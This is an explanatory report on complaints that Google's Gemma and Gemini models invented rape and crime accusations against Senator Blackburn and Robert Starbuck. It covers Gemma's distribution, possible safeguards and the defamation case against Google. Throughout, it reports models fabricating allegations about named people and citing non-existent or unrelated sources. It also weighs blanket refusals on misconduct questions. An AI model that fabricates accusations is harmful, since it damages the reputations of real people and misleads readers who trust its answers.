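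These studies don't measure false accusations, however well they are designed. Reasonable people disagree about whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, which was one of the Model Slant questions, but whether a state trooper accused Blackburn is a question of fact. A model could give a balanced answer about tariffs and still invent a crime by any politician the user asks about. Hall makes a related point, that "[n]eutrality and truth are not the same thing", and cites a February 2024 answer in which Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more.

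Google's study therefore doesn't disprove Blackburn's claim, and it concerns Gemini, while most of the 22 outputs allegedly came from Gemma. The studies that find a left-wing slant don't prove her claim either. The slant and the false accusations may be connected, since text that shifts a model's answers toward Democratic policy positions could also lead it to associate Republicans with wrongdoing. But Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) write that the causes of the liberal slant found in most commercial models "remain unclear", so it is too early to assume that one cause explains both. Researchers would have to measure political opinions and false accusations in the same models to see whether they are related.

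### False accusations against other people

Language models have also produced false criminal allegations against people with no connection to American conservatism. In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, learned that ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal. Hood had reported the bribery to the authorities and was never charged.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer combined this false story with correct details about his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf in March 2025.

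Google's search page produced a similar falsehood about Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler. In December 2025 he said that a First Nation community had cancelled his concert after an AI-written summary above Google's search results wrongly described him as a sex offender. The summary had apparently confused him with another man. The damage to MacIsaac was much the same as if a model had fabricated the story from memory, though the two kinds of error arise differently.

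These cases are strong evidence that a model can falsely accuse people without being politically biased. They can't show that it accuses everyone equally often, because nobody knows how many people asked about themselves and got a harmless answer. Suppose a model invents accusations about 15 per cent of Republican politicians and 10 per cent of Democratic ones. Someone who asked about 1,000 politicians from each party would find false accusations against 150 Republicans and 100 Democrats. A journalist could fill a long article with the 100 Democrats and wrongly conclude that the model treats both parties alike.

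## How did a model meant for developers reach the public?

When Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, it said it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model". That is true in the narrow sense that Google never marketed Gemma as an assistant, as it did Gemini. But almost anyone could use Gemma with a little effort, and Google had set up or encouraged most of the ways to do so. Its documents describe a plan in which developers would build consumer products from Gemma, but nothing in the plan ensured that a developer had worked on the model before the public used it.

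### A declaration at the door

Visitors to AI Studio could chat with Gemma by typing into a box once they had accepted Google's terms. In its post about the removal, Google said users also had to attest that they were developers. It did not mention checking this, so people who weren't developers could presumably have got in by saying they were.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which also cover AI Studio, took effect on 20 May 2025. They required users to be at least 18 and in a region where Google offered the service. They did not require users to be developers, so people must have made that declaration elsewhere, perhaps in a sign-up box. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists revisions on 25 September, 7 October and 17 October. If Starbuck's August outputs came from AI Studio, the May terms applied to them, but a later version was in force when Blackburn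 wrote her letter.

By 18 December, seven weeks after the removal, Google had apparently added an explicit restriction on who could use AI Studio and the API. The restriction also appears in the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 23 March 2026. These terms limit both services to developers building with Google's models for "professional or business purposes" and rule out consumer use. It is unclear whether the complaints about Gemma prompted the change.

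The new wording is clearer, but it fits some users badly. A hobbyist programmer is a developer without a business purpose, while a Senate aide who tests a chatbot for work has a professional purpose but isn't building anything. Google would find it hard to tell either of them from an engineer at a software company by a few prompts.

Some people may have ignored the distinction on purpose. remio, a company that sells an AI assistant, claims in its blog post *New Google AI Studio Terms Ban Consumer Use* that thousands of enthusiasts had moved to AI Studio because the Gemini app refused too many requests and gave them less control. The company offers no evidence for that number, but a free page with adjustable settings would appeal to people who like to experiment with chatbots.

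Google warned in the May terms that its services "may sometimes provide inaccurate or offensive content" and advised users to be careful before relying on or publishing that content. Users can easily miss a warning in the terms because they read the model's answers on a different page, possibly months later.

AI Studio had an advantage over most other ways of using Gemma because Google could see what happened there. Under the May terms, Google could use prompts and answers from unpaid use to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them after Google had disconnected them from the user's account. If the story about the state trooper came from free use of AI Studio, Google may have had a copy of the complete exchange, which nobody has published. The exchange would have been harder to find if Google didn't know which account to look for.

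### What Google wrote about Gemma's users

Google's descriptions of Gemma partly support its claim. Google Cloud's *Use Gemma open models* describes the models as "intended for the AI development community to extend and take further". Google's *Intended Use Statement*, last updated in April 2026, calls Gemma a starting point for developers and researchers, "not a finished product", and says it "does not perform specific tasks directly". That last description fits the pre-trained versions, but an instruction-tuned Gemma answers questions as soon as somebody starts it.

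The model cards from 2025 are more ambiguous. In *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, the card for a compressed version of the largest Gemma 3 model, Google describes Gemma 3 as "well-suited" to tasks "including question answering" and lists "customer service" and "virtual assistants" among the intended uses. Most people who use customer-service chatbots are consumers, so Google must have expected consumers to read text written by Gemma.

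The same card repeats Google's warning that its models "are not knowledge bases". This doesn't strictly contradict the recommendation to use Gemma for answering questions, because a shop could give Gemma its returns policy and have it answer from that document, which is much easier than recalling facts about a senator. But anyone who stopped reading at "question answering", near the top of the card, would have misunderstood what Gemma could do.

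Google's examples of possible products include a mathematics tutor for schoolchildren, a personalised trip planner and a tool for managing home finances, all of which are consumer products. The tutor is a strange example because the API terms forbid developers to build services that people under 18 are likely to use. A developer who wanted to build such a tutor would have to run their own copy of Gemma.

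*Gemma-fied!* (2025), a July post by Google's India team, presented Gemma as part of a commitment to making AI technology "accessible to all". The post is mainly about Indian developers, so "all" may just mean developers with small budgets. Still, the phrase would have been odd for a model that Google wanted to keep from the public.

These documents suggest that Google saw developers as Gemma's direct users and consumers as the people who would use the results. Its October statement left out this role for consumers. The AI Studio page caused trouble because consumers could use Gemma there before any developer had adapted it.

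### The other ways in

Gemma stayed available through the API after Google removed it from AI Studio. Developers need a key to use the API, but people who use their apps don't need one or have to declare that they are developers. Google's terms restrict the age and location of these users, so the company clearly expected the API's output to reach people who had never visited AI Studio.

In May 2025 Google told API developers to lower the safety settings only "if necessary and appropriate for your use case". Under the March 2026 terms, developers are responsible for choosing the safety settings and "factuality tools". The mention of factuality is new, and it leaves developers to decide how to prevent false statements.

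Google Cloud customers can also run their own copy of Gemma on computers they rent from Google and retrain it for particular tasks. Apart from supplying the machines, Google leaves almost every decision to the customer.

People can download the model itself from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, or from Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists. On Hugging Face they log in and accept Google's licence. According to the page, "[r]equests are processed immediately", so nobody reviews who they are or what they plan to do.

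Running the model on a home computer takes little skill. The Hugging Face page for the compressed Gemma 3 has instructions for more than half a dozen programs. With Ollama, one line of text downloads the model and starts it. Others, such as LM Studio and Jan, provide a chat window much like a commercial assistant's. Google's own documentation links to guides for LM Studio and Ollama under the heading "Run locally with a Chat UI or integrate via API", so Google was helping people set up at home the kind of chat page it had removed from AI Studio.

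Other companies offer Gemma too. The chip maker NVIDIA describes it in *Gemma 3 model* as "ready for commercial use" and says that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. NVIDIA also runs a trial service for a model partly covered by Google's Gemma terms, but trial users accept NVIDIA's terms as well.

This is how the routes compared in the autumn of 2025:

| Route | Who could get in | What they saw | Who set instructions and filters | Who could add warnings | Who kept logs | Who updated the model |
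| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Studio chat page, until 31 October | Adults in supported regions who accepted the terms and declared that they were developers | A prompt box with adjustable settings | The user, on top of Google's safety features | Google | Google | Google |
| Gemini API | Developers with a key, and anyone who used their apps | Whatever the app showed | The developer, on top of Google's safety features | The developer | Google, and the developer if they wished | Google |
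| Google Cloud | Customers with an account, and anyone who used their apps | Whatever the customer built | The customer | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Download from Hugging Face or Kaggle | Anyone with an account who accepted the licence | Files and a model card | Whoever downloaded the files | Google, on the model card | Nobody, unless someone set up logging | Whoever downloaded the files, by fetching a newer version |
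| Program on a home computer or phone | Anyone with a suitable device | Usually a chat window | The user and the program's maker | The program's maker | Usually the user's own device | The user |
| Another company's app | Anyone the company let in | The company's product, perhaps with Gemma mentioned only in the small print | The company | The company | The company | The company |

Google tried to control the last three routes through its licence. The *Gemma Terms of Use* in force in 2025 required anyone who passed Gemma on to include Google's use restrictions in their own agreement, provide a copy of the terms and label any files they had changed. A company could meet all of these paperwork requirements and still offer a small Gemma model as a general chatbot, with no search and no warning that it makes things up about people.

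The use restrictions were also poorly suited to dealing with falsehoods that the model made up. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids people to generate content that "violates any individual's or entity's rights". Deliberately prompting Gemma to write a libel breaks that rule, but a person who sincerely asks whether a senator has faced an accusation may also get a false story, and cannot know beforehand that the answer will break the rule.

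Google's current *Gemma Terms of Use*, from April 2026, still cover Gemma 1 to 3. They make users "solely responsible for Outputs and their subsequent uses", but don't settle who is liable to the subject of a false story. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use it reasonably believes breaks the terms. It can cut off an API customer's key, but it has no practical way to restrict someone who runs Gemma on an offline laptop.

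### Two hundred million people?

In her November letter, Blackburn called Gemma a model "downloaded by more than 200 million people". She gave no source, and she seems to have reported the number of downloads as a number of people.

Google's published figures are all counts of downloads. Wiggers (2025) reported in *Google’s Gemma AI models surpass 150M downloads* that Omar Sanseviero of Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that Gemma had passed 150 million downloads and that developers had published more than 70,000 variants on Hugging Face. Google's *Gemma 4*, its launch post for the next generation of the model, put the total at more than 400 million by 2 April 2026. If growth was steady between those dates, the total was somewhere above 250 million when Blackburn wrote, so "more than 200 million" is quite plausible as a number of downloads.

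The number of people was probably far lower than the number of downloads. A developer who compares four sizes of Gemma downloads four models, and a server may fetch a fresh copy every time it starts. The total also covers the whole Gemma family, including specialised models such as EmbeddingGemma, which turns text into numbers for search and doesn't write answers.

In August 2026, Farabet and Lacombe announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* (2026) that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. That was about 600 million more than Google had reported 140 days earlier, or over four million a day. It seems unlikely that so many people were choosing to download a language model each day, so automated systems probably account for much of the total.

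But downloads can also understate how many people a model reaches. Farabet and Lacombe report that India's National Health Authority put Gemma 4 into Aarogya Setu 2.0, a health app with over 100 million Android downloads. The authority may have needed only a few copies of the model. The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* reports that the billion excludes copies built into Android and Chrome, according to a Google engineer.

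The download figures therefore don't measure how many people have read text from Gemma, let alone how many have seen a false accusation. The Indian app, for example, uses Gemma to convert medical reports into a standard format, which doesn't involve writing about American senators. But Blackburn was right that many copies of Gemma were beyond Google's control, and that would be true even if only one million people had downloaded it.

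### What the removal changed

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, which Whitwam describes as the place "where Gemma was most accessible". After 31 October, a curious visitor would have had to get an API key, install a program or find another company's chat page to ask Gemma a question. That would discourage people who had come across Gemma by accident. It would also prevent anyone from reading about an invented crime on a page with Google's name at the top, where the story could seem more believable.

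It would hardly have stopped anyone determined. Blackburn wrote that developers had already put the same weights into "hundreds of downstream applications", and that Google had not "contained" the model. She gave no source for that figure, but it is more likely too low than too high, since 70,000 variants had been published by May 2025.

The same fact means Google could not have fully met her demand that it shut its models down. The company could have closed the API and deleted its pages on Hugging Face and Kaggle, but existing copies would have kept working. Google also had no general legal right to recall them. Its current terms for Gemma 1 to 3 require users to delete their copies only if Google ends their licence, which it may do only if they have broken the terms.

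For the same reason, Google can't correct the copies that people already have. If its engineers had found a way to stop Gemma 3 from inventing accusations, they could have updated the model on the API for every developer at once, but downloaded copies would have stayed the same until someone replaced them. Anyone who downloaded the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in 2025 still has the same parameters, and will probably get a similar false answer about Blackburn if Castro is right to blame that model.

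The removal also made it harder for Google to detect the problem, because Google could no longer see the questions of anyone who moved from AI Studio to a program on their own computer. If that program then produced a story about another senator, Google would learn of it only if the user complained.

Android Authority interpreted the removal as a change of strategy, in which Google would offer capable models only through "controlled API access" and pause public access "until guardrails improve". But anyone could download Gemma throughout this period, and the pause in AI Studio lasted about five months.

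### Gemma's return to AI Studio

Google released Gemma 4 in four sizes on 2 April 2026. It offered the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, in AI Studio from the start, and the two smallest in Google AI Edge Gallery, an app for running models on a phone. Google doesn't seem to have announced a second removal, so the larger models are probably still in AI Studio in October 2026. Google didn't mention bringing back Gemma 3 in the launch post.

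Visitors to AI Studio can chat with a Gemma model again, though the terms now explicitly exclude consumers. The models there are much larger than the one Castro blamed, which may make them less likely to produce a false accusation, but keeping consumers out still depends on users following the terms.

Google also gave up most of its legal control over what people do with the model. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model if they keep the required notices. The licence lists no forbidden uses and gives Google no right to restrict a user remotely. In the launch post, Google promised developers "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models". The Next Web (2026) considered the new licence the most important commercial part of the launch, because the old restrictions had kept some companies from using Gemma.

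Dropping those restrictions removed little practical protection, since Google could hardly enforce them against private users. But the change shows that the dispute with Blackburn had little effect on Google's plans for open models. Five months after she demanded that Google shut Gemma down, the company released a more capable version with fewer conditions.

Developer models and consumer products have also become less separate on phones. Chou and Chang (2026) explain in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that Gemma 4 is the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano, the model built into Android phones. They expected the first devices with Gemini Nano 4 later in 2026. According to The Next Web, Google is building it on the two smallest Gemma 4 models. Describing Gemma as "powered by Gemini" was a mistake in 2025, but consumers will soon have a Gemini model based on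 Gemma on their phones. Google can add its own instructions and filters, so the product may behave quite differently from the downloaded model. Once the phones ship, however, the company could no longer claim that it keeps the Gemma family away from consumers.

### The case for and against open release

Asking people to declare that they are developers is a weak barrier because they can easily lie. Many would not think of it as lying, since anyone who tries out a chatbot might consider themselves something of a developer. The declaration does tell honest visitors that the site may not be meant for them. It may also help Google argue later that a user broke the rules, but that does not help the person the model has accused.

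Google could have applied a stricter check in AI Studio, because it runs the page. A stricter check would achieve much less for downloads, because one approved developer can publish a copy that everyone else can use. The licence for Gemma 4 expressly allows this.

But open release lets researchers study a model more fully than a closed product does. Ferrando and colleagues could examine the internal workings of Gemma 2 only because its weights are public, and the same access makes Blackburn's complaint about bias much easier to test on Gemma than on Gemini.

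Developers have also adapted Gemma to purposes that Google would have been unlikely to pursue alone. The Bulgarian institute INSAIT used it to build a model designed primarily for Bulgarian. Researchers from Yale and Google used it to build C2S-Scale, which interprets data about individual cells. In Google's own account, Farabet and Lacombe credit C2S-Scale with discovering a possible route for cancer therapy, which researchers then confirmed in living cells. This is a serious use of an open model, though a result in cells is a long way from a treatment.

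Privacy is another good reason to run a model at home. Someone who wants help with a medical letter or a divorce can use Gemma on a laptop without sending the text to anyone. Google tells users of the unpaid version of AI Studio not to enter personal information because human reviewers may read it. When Gemma runs on a laptop, Google has no logs of what it is given or what it writes, so a patient's letter stays private, but Google also can't see a false accusation. There is no obvious way to let Google detect such accusations without giving up that privacy.

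A developer could build a background-check service on a small Gemma model and sell it to landlords. If the model invented criminal records, applicants might never find out why they were turned down, and Google would have no logs to search. Withdrawing Gemma would do little to prevent this, because other companies also publish open models. Google launched Gemma to compete with families such as Meta's Llama.

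Most of the benefits of open release, however, don't require a public chat page. Researchers and app developers can use downloads and the API, as they did during the five months when Gemma was missing from AI Studio. The page saves developers some time when they compare models, but that is a modest benefit to weigh against false accusations of rape, at least for models as small and as poor at recalling facts as the one Castro describes. If Google did offer even the smallest Gemma models on its own site, that decision is harder to defend than publishing the weights.

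Keeping Gemma entirely closed would not have solved the problem either. Starbuck attributes six of the 22 outputs to Gemini, whose weights Google has never released.

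## Could Google have prevented the fabrications?

Axios reported that Google defended itself by saying that all large language models fabricate. Blackburn replied that Gemini had fabricated nothing when given the same question about her. In her November letter, she concluded that the harm was "neither inevitable nor inherent to the technology", and that Google had released Gemma without safeguards it already knew how to build.

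Google could probably have prevented most of the fabricated rape accusations on its own web pages, even though it is right that nobody has built a useful language model that never fabricates. Some safeguards would have had far greater drawbacks than others. Google had much less control over the copies of Gemma that other people run, because most safeguards are software around the model that isn't distributed with its parameters.

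### What Gemini's answer proves

Gemini's better answer could have come from its larger size or from a web search. If search made the difference, Google could have connected Gemma to a search engine. If size did, Google could have offered only larger models on its page. Either way, her result doesn't show that Google could have made a very small model answer reliably from memory.

If Castro is right that only the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave the false answer, Google could have avoided this particular accusation by keeping its smallest models out of AI Studio. Blackburn was complaining about this kind of deployment choice.

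Starbuck's complaint complicates Blackburn's argument. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, he alleges that on 26 August 2025 Gemini falsely stated that a woman had publicly accused him of raping her after a concert in Nashville, and cited three articles that do not exist. If his account is correct, Gemini fabricated a rape accusation against him, as Gemma did against Blackburn. The invented articles suggest that Gemini was answering without web search that day, although systems with search also make up some of their links.

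Separating the effects of model size and search would require asking Gemma and Gemini the question many times, each with and without search. Neither Google nor Blackburn has published such a test.

### Search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much search helps models answer difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming. The researchers held three-turn conversations with each model and told it to cite sources for factual claims. A second model checked a sample of those claims, or the whole answer for programming questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed 60.0 per cent of these checks without search and 30.2 per cent with it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in its "thinking" mode, search reduced the failure rate from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent. The questions were deliberately obscure, so these rates are much higher than in everyday use, and newer models may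 do better.

Search was much better at removing invented sources than at keeping the model's claims faithful to real ones. On the research questions, search cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, but 29.5 per cent of its claims still lacked support in the source it cited. Giving Gemma a search engine would probably have removed most of the dead links, but the model could still have attached a false claim to a real article.

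Fan and colleagues could not test Gemini with search, because their checker could not open the links it returned. Google's own researchers, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), tested it with search on a different set of questions. They report in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, answered 60.0 per cent of 1,884 questions correctly when it could search. It declined to answer 21.5 per cent, which leaves about 18 per cent wrong. The researchers had already removed every question that this model answered correctly without search, so nearly all of the 60 per cent is a gain from searching, though the model might have got a few right by luck on a second attempt without it.

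These questions all have an answer somewhere, but a search for an accusation against Blackburn would have found none before her letter. Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not fully solve the problem, because a model trained to guess may still guess when the search finds nothing. A very small model may also misuse what it finds, since the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did poorly at sticking to a document it was given.

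Gemma's parameters don't include a search engine, so anyone who runs the model at home can use search with it only if they or the maker of their program connects one.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Asking a model to abstain, the simplest approach, may not work. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned leading models in the prompt that wrong answers carried severe penalties, but the models still almost never declined to answer test questions in mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science.

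They then built the penalty into the training. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a number of points that they varied. As with test scores, a developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 95 per cent sure would set the penalty at 19 points. In experiments with logic puzzles, raising the penalty moved models from answering aggressively to answering cautiously. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from varying the reward for "I don't know" in several models.

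This training can teach a model to decline every question, as *KARL* (2026) shows with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. The model answers each question several times, and the better attempts are rewarded. When no attempt is correct, "I don't know" gets a higher reward than a wrong answer. If this happens on most questions, the model learns to decline them all. Its attempts then no longer differ, so it stops learning.

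Declining nearly all questions about real people might be quite a good outcome for a very small Gemma, though it would be a failure for most products. The one-billion-parameter version gets so few short factual questions right that it would lose very little by declining nearly all of them. Developers could still use it for product chatbots and customer-service assistants, which, as Castro points out, don't need political knowledge.

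Companies differ a great deal in how often their models decline. These are the results, in per cent, from another test by Cheng and colleagues, in which models answered 2,104 hard questions without search:

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong or unclear (the remainder) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 5.1 | 64.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 20.4 | 10.5 | 69.1 |
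| Anthropic Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3 | 45.1 | 34.6 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered three times as many questions correctly as Claude 4 Sonnet but gave about as many wrong answers, because it rarely declined to answer. All five models were available by the time of the outputs Starbuck complains about, so this is fairly strong evidence that Google could have made Gemini more cautious. Its competitors had already made their own models more cautious, though those models gave fewer correct answers as a result. However, the test has no yes-or-no questions, and every question has an answer in Wikipedia, so it doesn't measure how often any of these models would invent an accusation.

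A model that is cautious about obscure facts might not be as cautious with a question like Blackburn's. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to decline when the artwork or paper in the question was wholly fictitious than when it was real but little known. They suspect that a few traces of a work in the training data make a model more likely to guess. Blackburn's question combines a real, well-known person with a nonexistent accusation, and may be harder for models than either type of question in the experiment.

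Abstention is the only safeguard discussed here that Google could have built into Gemma itself. Everyone who downloads an instruction-tuned model gets whatever caution its training produced, but they can also remove it, sometimes by accident. Fan and colleagues cite Song and colleagues' warning that further reinforcement training, which rewards a model for good answers, can make it less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

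### Requiring a source and checking it

A stricter system would allow an allegation about a named person only if a retrieved page supports it. A developer can put this rule in the hidden instructions that precede the user's question, but models that ignored a warning about penalties may well ignore this too. It is safer to enforce the rule with ordinary software that checks the model's finished answer for sentences connecting a name with a crime or other misconduct, and deletes any that no retrieved page supports.

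Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well such a rule prevents false accusations. Its effectiveness depends heavily on how the software checks whether a page supports a claim. Testing only whether the link opens would have caught the error pages Blackburn reported but not the unrelated articles. Starbuck alleges that a link Gemma offered as evidence that he had abused a teenager led to the general news page of the website Mediaite, and that link would have passed the test.

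Something therefore has to read the page, and a second language model can do this at reasonable cost. Fan and colleagues' checker picks out the claims in an answer, runs up to five rounds of searches for each and reads the full text of the most promising sources. They compared it with two human readers on about 120 claims from ten answers. It agreed with the humans on 97.0 per cent of the references, and on 87.9 per cent of the judgements about whether the source supported the claim. The two humans agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent of those judgements. The searches for all ten answers cost about 11 cents in total, plus the cost of running the model.

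An 88 per cent agreement rate is impressive for a machine, but too low to rely on alone when the claim is that somebody committed rape. The other 12 per cent includes both false claims the checker accepted and true ones it rejected. If it missed 5 per cent of false accusations, 50 out of every 1,000 would get through.

The checker also has to be a capable model. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on finding and correcting false statements. Search helped throughout, and it helped the weaker models most, but even with search they could do worse than the strongest models without it. Google would therefore have been unwise to use one small Gemma model to check another. It could have used Gemini, but then developers would no longer have seen Gemma's own output, which the page exists to show.

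A company that builds on Gemma has to set up its own source rule and checker, and a private user who runs the model in a chat program is unlikely to do so.

### Blocking names

OpenAI has used a much cruder method, which blocks certain names without changing the model. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write one of them. *3rd December 2024* (Willison, 2024) lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to a report by Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter stops the model's output before it reaches the user.

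ChatGPT falsely linked Hood, an Australian mayor, to bribery. Turley's case is closer to Blackburn's. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT invented a sexual-harassment scandal about him and cited a Washington Post article as its source. OpenAI's reasons for blocking the other names are less clear. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismissed Edwards' explanation as speculation. Edwards replied in a comment that the filter dates from April 2023, after OpenAI settled with Hood, and exists to prevent false claims about people.

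A filter like this might have helped Starbuck a great deal, since all 22 outputs came after his lawyers' letters to Google. If those outputs appeared on pages that Google ran, a block on his name would have stopped them all. But Google would have had to cover AI Studio as well as the Gemini app. OpenAI blocked the names only in its consumer apps and not in its API, as Willison points out, so copying its approach exactly could have missed Gemma.

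But a name filter works only after somebody has complained, and Blackburn apparently had no reason to complain before October. It also blocks everything else about the person. TechRound reports that users had trouble with unrelated tasks when a blocked name appeared in their text. The filter also affects other people with the same name, and "David Mayer" is a common name. OpenAI soon unblocked that name while the other five stayed blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

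Blocking answers about a named person may be a fair tradeoff for a private citizen who has asked for it. It would be a bad one for a senator, because voters could no longer ask the chatbot how she had voted. A filter on Google's servers also wouldn't affect anyone who runs Gemma themselves.

### Warnings

Adams notes in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that Google says a disclaimer about accuracy applies to the use of its AI. Whatever its legal weight, a disclaimer doesn't change what the model writes. It might make readers more sceptical, but no one involved in the dispute has offered a measurement of that effect.

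A general warning probably does little. It appears under every answer, true or false, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart, and it often gets lost when people pass a story on. The woman from the mothers' group who questioned Starbuck had apparently heard about the accusations from someone else's search. A more specific warning, such as "This model cannot look up facts about real people", might work better if it appeared only when the question contained a name.

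A warning on Google's page doesn't appear when people run the model elsewhere. Google could train a model to include warnings in its answers, and that behavior would be part of the parameters people download. Gemma allegedly did something like this when it urged caution before telling a false story about Starbuck, but if anything, the solemn tone probably made the story more convincing.

### What a refusal would withhold

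Google could have avoided many of these problems by training its models to refuse all questions about sexual misconduct by named people, which would take little effort. But the models would then also refuse questions about people who did commit sexual misconduct. Gemma allegedly likened Starbuck to Harvey Weinstein, whom a Los Angeles jury convicted of rape in 2022. A model that refused all such questions couldn't tell users about that conviction.

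The loss from refusing may be larger than it first seems. In the earlier example of 1,000 politicians, a refusal protects the 980 who face no accusation from a false answer, but the 20 who do face one probably account for most of the questions, because people mostly ask about accusations they have heard of. Voters would lose information about candidates, and people who have made public accusations would find them missing from a widely used source.

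If a chatbot refuses selectively, answering "no" when asked about misconduct by most senators but "I can't discuss that" about one, users will suspect that senator of misconduct.

When a model without search refuses to say whether someone has been accused of sexual misconduct, users lose much less than when a model with search does, because a "yes" without search is weak evidence. Google could reasonably have had the smallest Gemma models refuse such questions while letting Gemini answer them from sources. If a search finds nothing, "I found no report of such an accusation" is more accurate than "no", since the search can miss a local newspaper or a court file.

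### The Blackburn question, step by step

Suppose Google had combined search, a source rule and a second model. The question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", which Blackburn quoted in her first letter, would then go through these steps:

1. The software recognises a name and an alleged crime, so it holds back any answer until it has searched. This step would miss "Who is Marsha Blackburn?", a question that could also lead to an invented accusation. The software must therefore examine the answer as well as the question.
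2. The search runs. In September 2025 it would presumably have found pages about her career and no accusation. Today it finds coverage of this dispute, such as Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*. It may also find the article in which Fortune (2025) quotes Gemma's false answer.
3. The model writes a draft. A good one would be "I found no report that anyone has accused her of rape. In 2025 a Google model produced a false story saying so." A bad one would be "Yes. According to Fortune, a state trooper accused her during her 1987 campaign."
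4. The source rule looks for a page that supports the draft. The good draft passes. The bad draft may pass too, because the Fortune article is real and contains almost the same words. A rule that only matches words would miss that Fortune was quoting a fabrication.
5. The second model reads the whole article and decides whether it reports an accusation by a person or a false statement by a program. It should reject the bad draft, as the article makes the difference clear. If it saw only a search snippet that began in the middle of the quotation, it could easily get this wrong.
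6. The user gets the good draft. If the second model has rejected the draft, the software substitutes a fixed reply that it found no reliable report of an accusation. If the second model has made a mistake, the user gets the false story with a link to a respectable magazine, which is arguably worse than a dead link.

In September 2025 the main risk would have been that the model would answer from memory when the search found nothing. The source rule handles that case well, because no page about a state trooper existed. The rule is weaker now that journalists have written about the fabrication.

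The system must repeat these steps for every new message. Fan and colleagues found that between 3 and 20 per cent of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, so a false story that gets through once may return when the user asks for details. Someone who runs the smallest Gemma on a laptop skips all six steps.

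## Can Google be held liable for what its models said?

A court could hold Google liable for some of these outputs, but no US court seems to have held an AI company liable for defamation over a language model's output yet. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court decided only that Starbuck may try to prove his case. She wrote in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that the case reveals "a new frontier for defamation law", but that she could decide Google's motion using established cases and a rule that favours plaintiffs early in a lawsuit.

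### What Starbuck has to prove

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Under Delaware law, the defendant must have published a defamatory statement about the plaintiff, the person who received it must have understood that it was defamatory, and the plaintiff must have suffered an injury. Publishing a statement means communicating it to someone other than the person it is about, such as that person's employer.

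Delaware does not require plaintiffs to prove a particular loss when they sue over certain kinds of statement. Lawyers call these statements defamation per se, and the standard example is a false accusation of a serious crime. Starbuck sued on this basis.

Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public figures who sue for defamation must also prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, hatred of the plaintiff is neither necessary nor sufficient. Carelessness isn't enough either, and the proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Both sides accept for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure. Blackburn, a senator, would face the same burden if she sued.

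When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. At a newspaper, lawyers can question the reporter and editor about what they believed. But presumably nobody at Google read the story about Starbuck's supposed ex-wife before a user saw it, so Starbuck has to show what Google's employees knew about the model's answers in general, or about earlier answers like this one.

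### The difference between possible and plausible

A motion to dismiss asks a judge to end a case before discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the plaintiff could then win. Federal courts require the claim to be plausible, while Delaware's courts require only that recovery be "reasonably conceivable". Adams describes Delaware's standard as closer to possibility and the federal standard as somewhere between possibility and probability. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss the case, including Delaware's "unusually permissive" rules.

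Google cited two earlier Delaware rulings to argue for a higher standard in defamation cases, where a weak lawsuit can discourage people from speaking. Adams traced the idea to federal decisions and found no Delaware case that had definitively adopted it. She therefore applied the ordinary standard, and she spends much of her opinion explaining that what Google calls unlikely is still possible.

### Publication

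Google argued that Starbuck had not alleged who received the 22 outputs or under what circumstances. It relied on *Schweitzer v. LCR Capital Partners* (2020), in which the same court dismissed a claim because the plaintiff had not indicated "even generally" who heard the statement. Starbuck replied that his complaint described enough recipients and that he did not have to name them.

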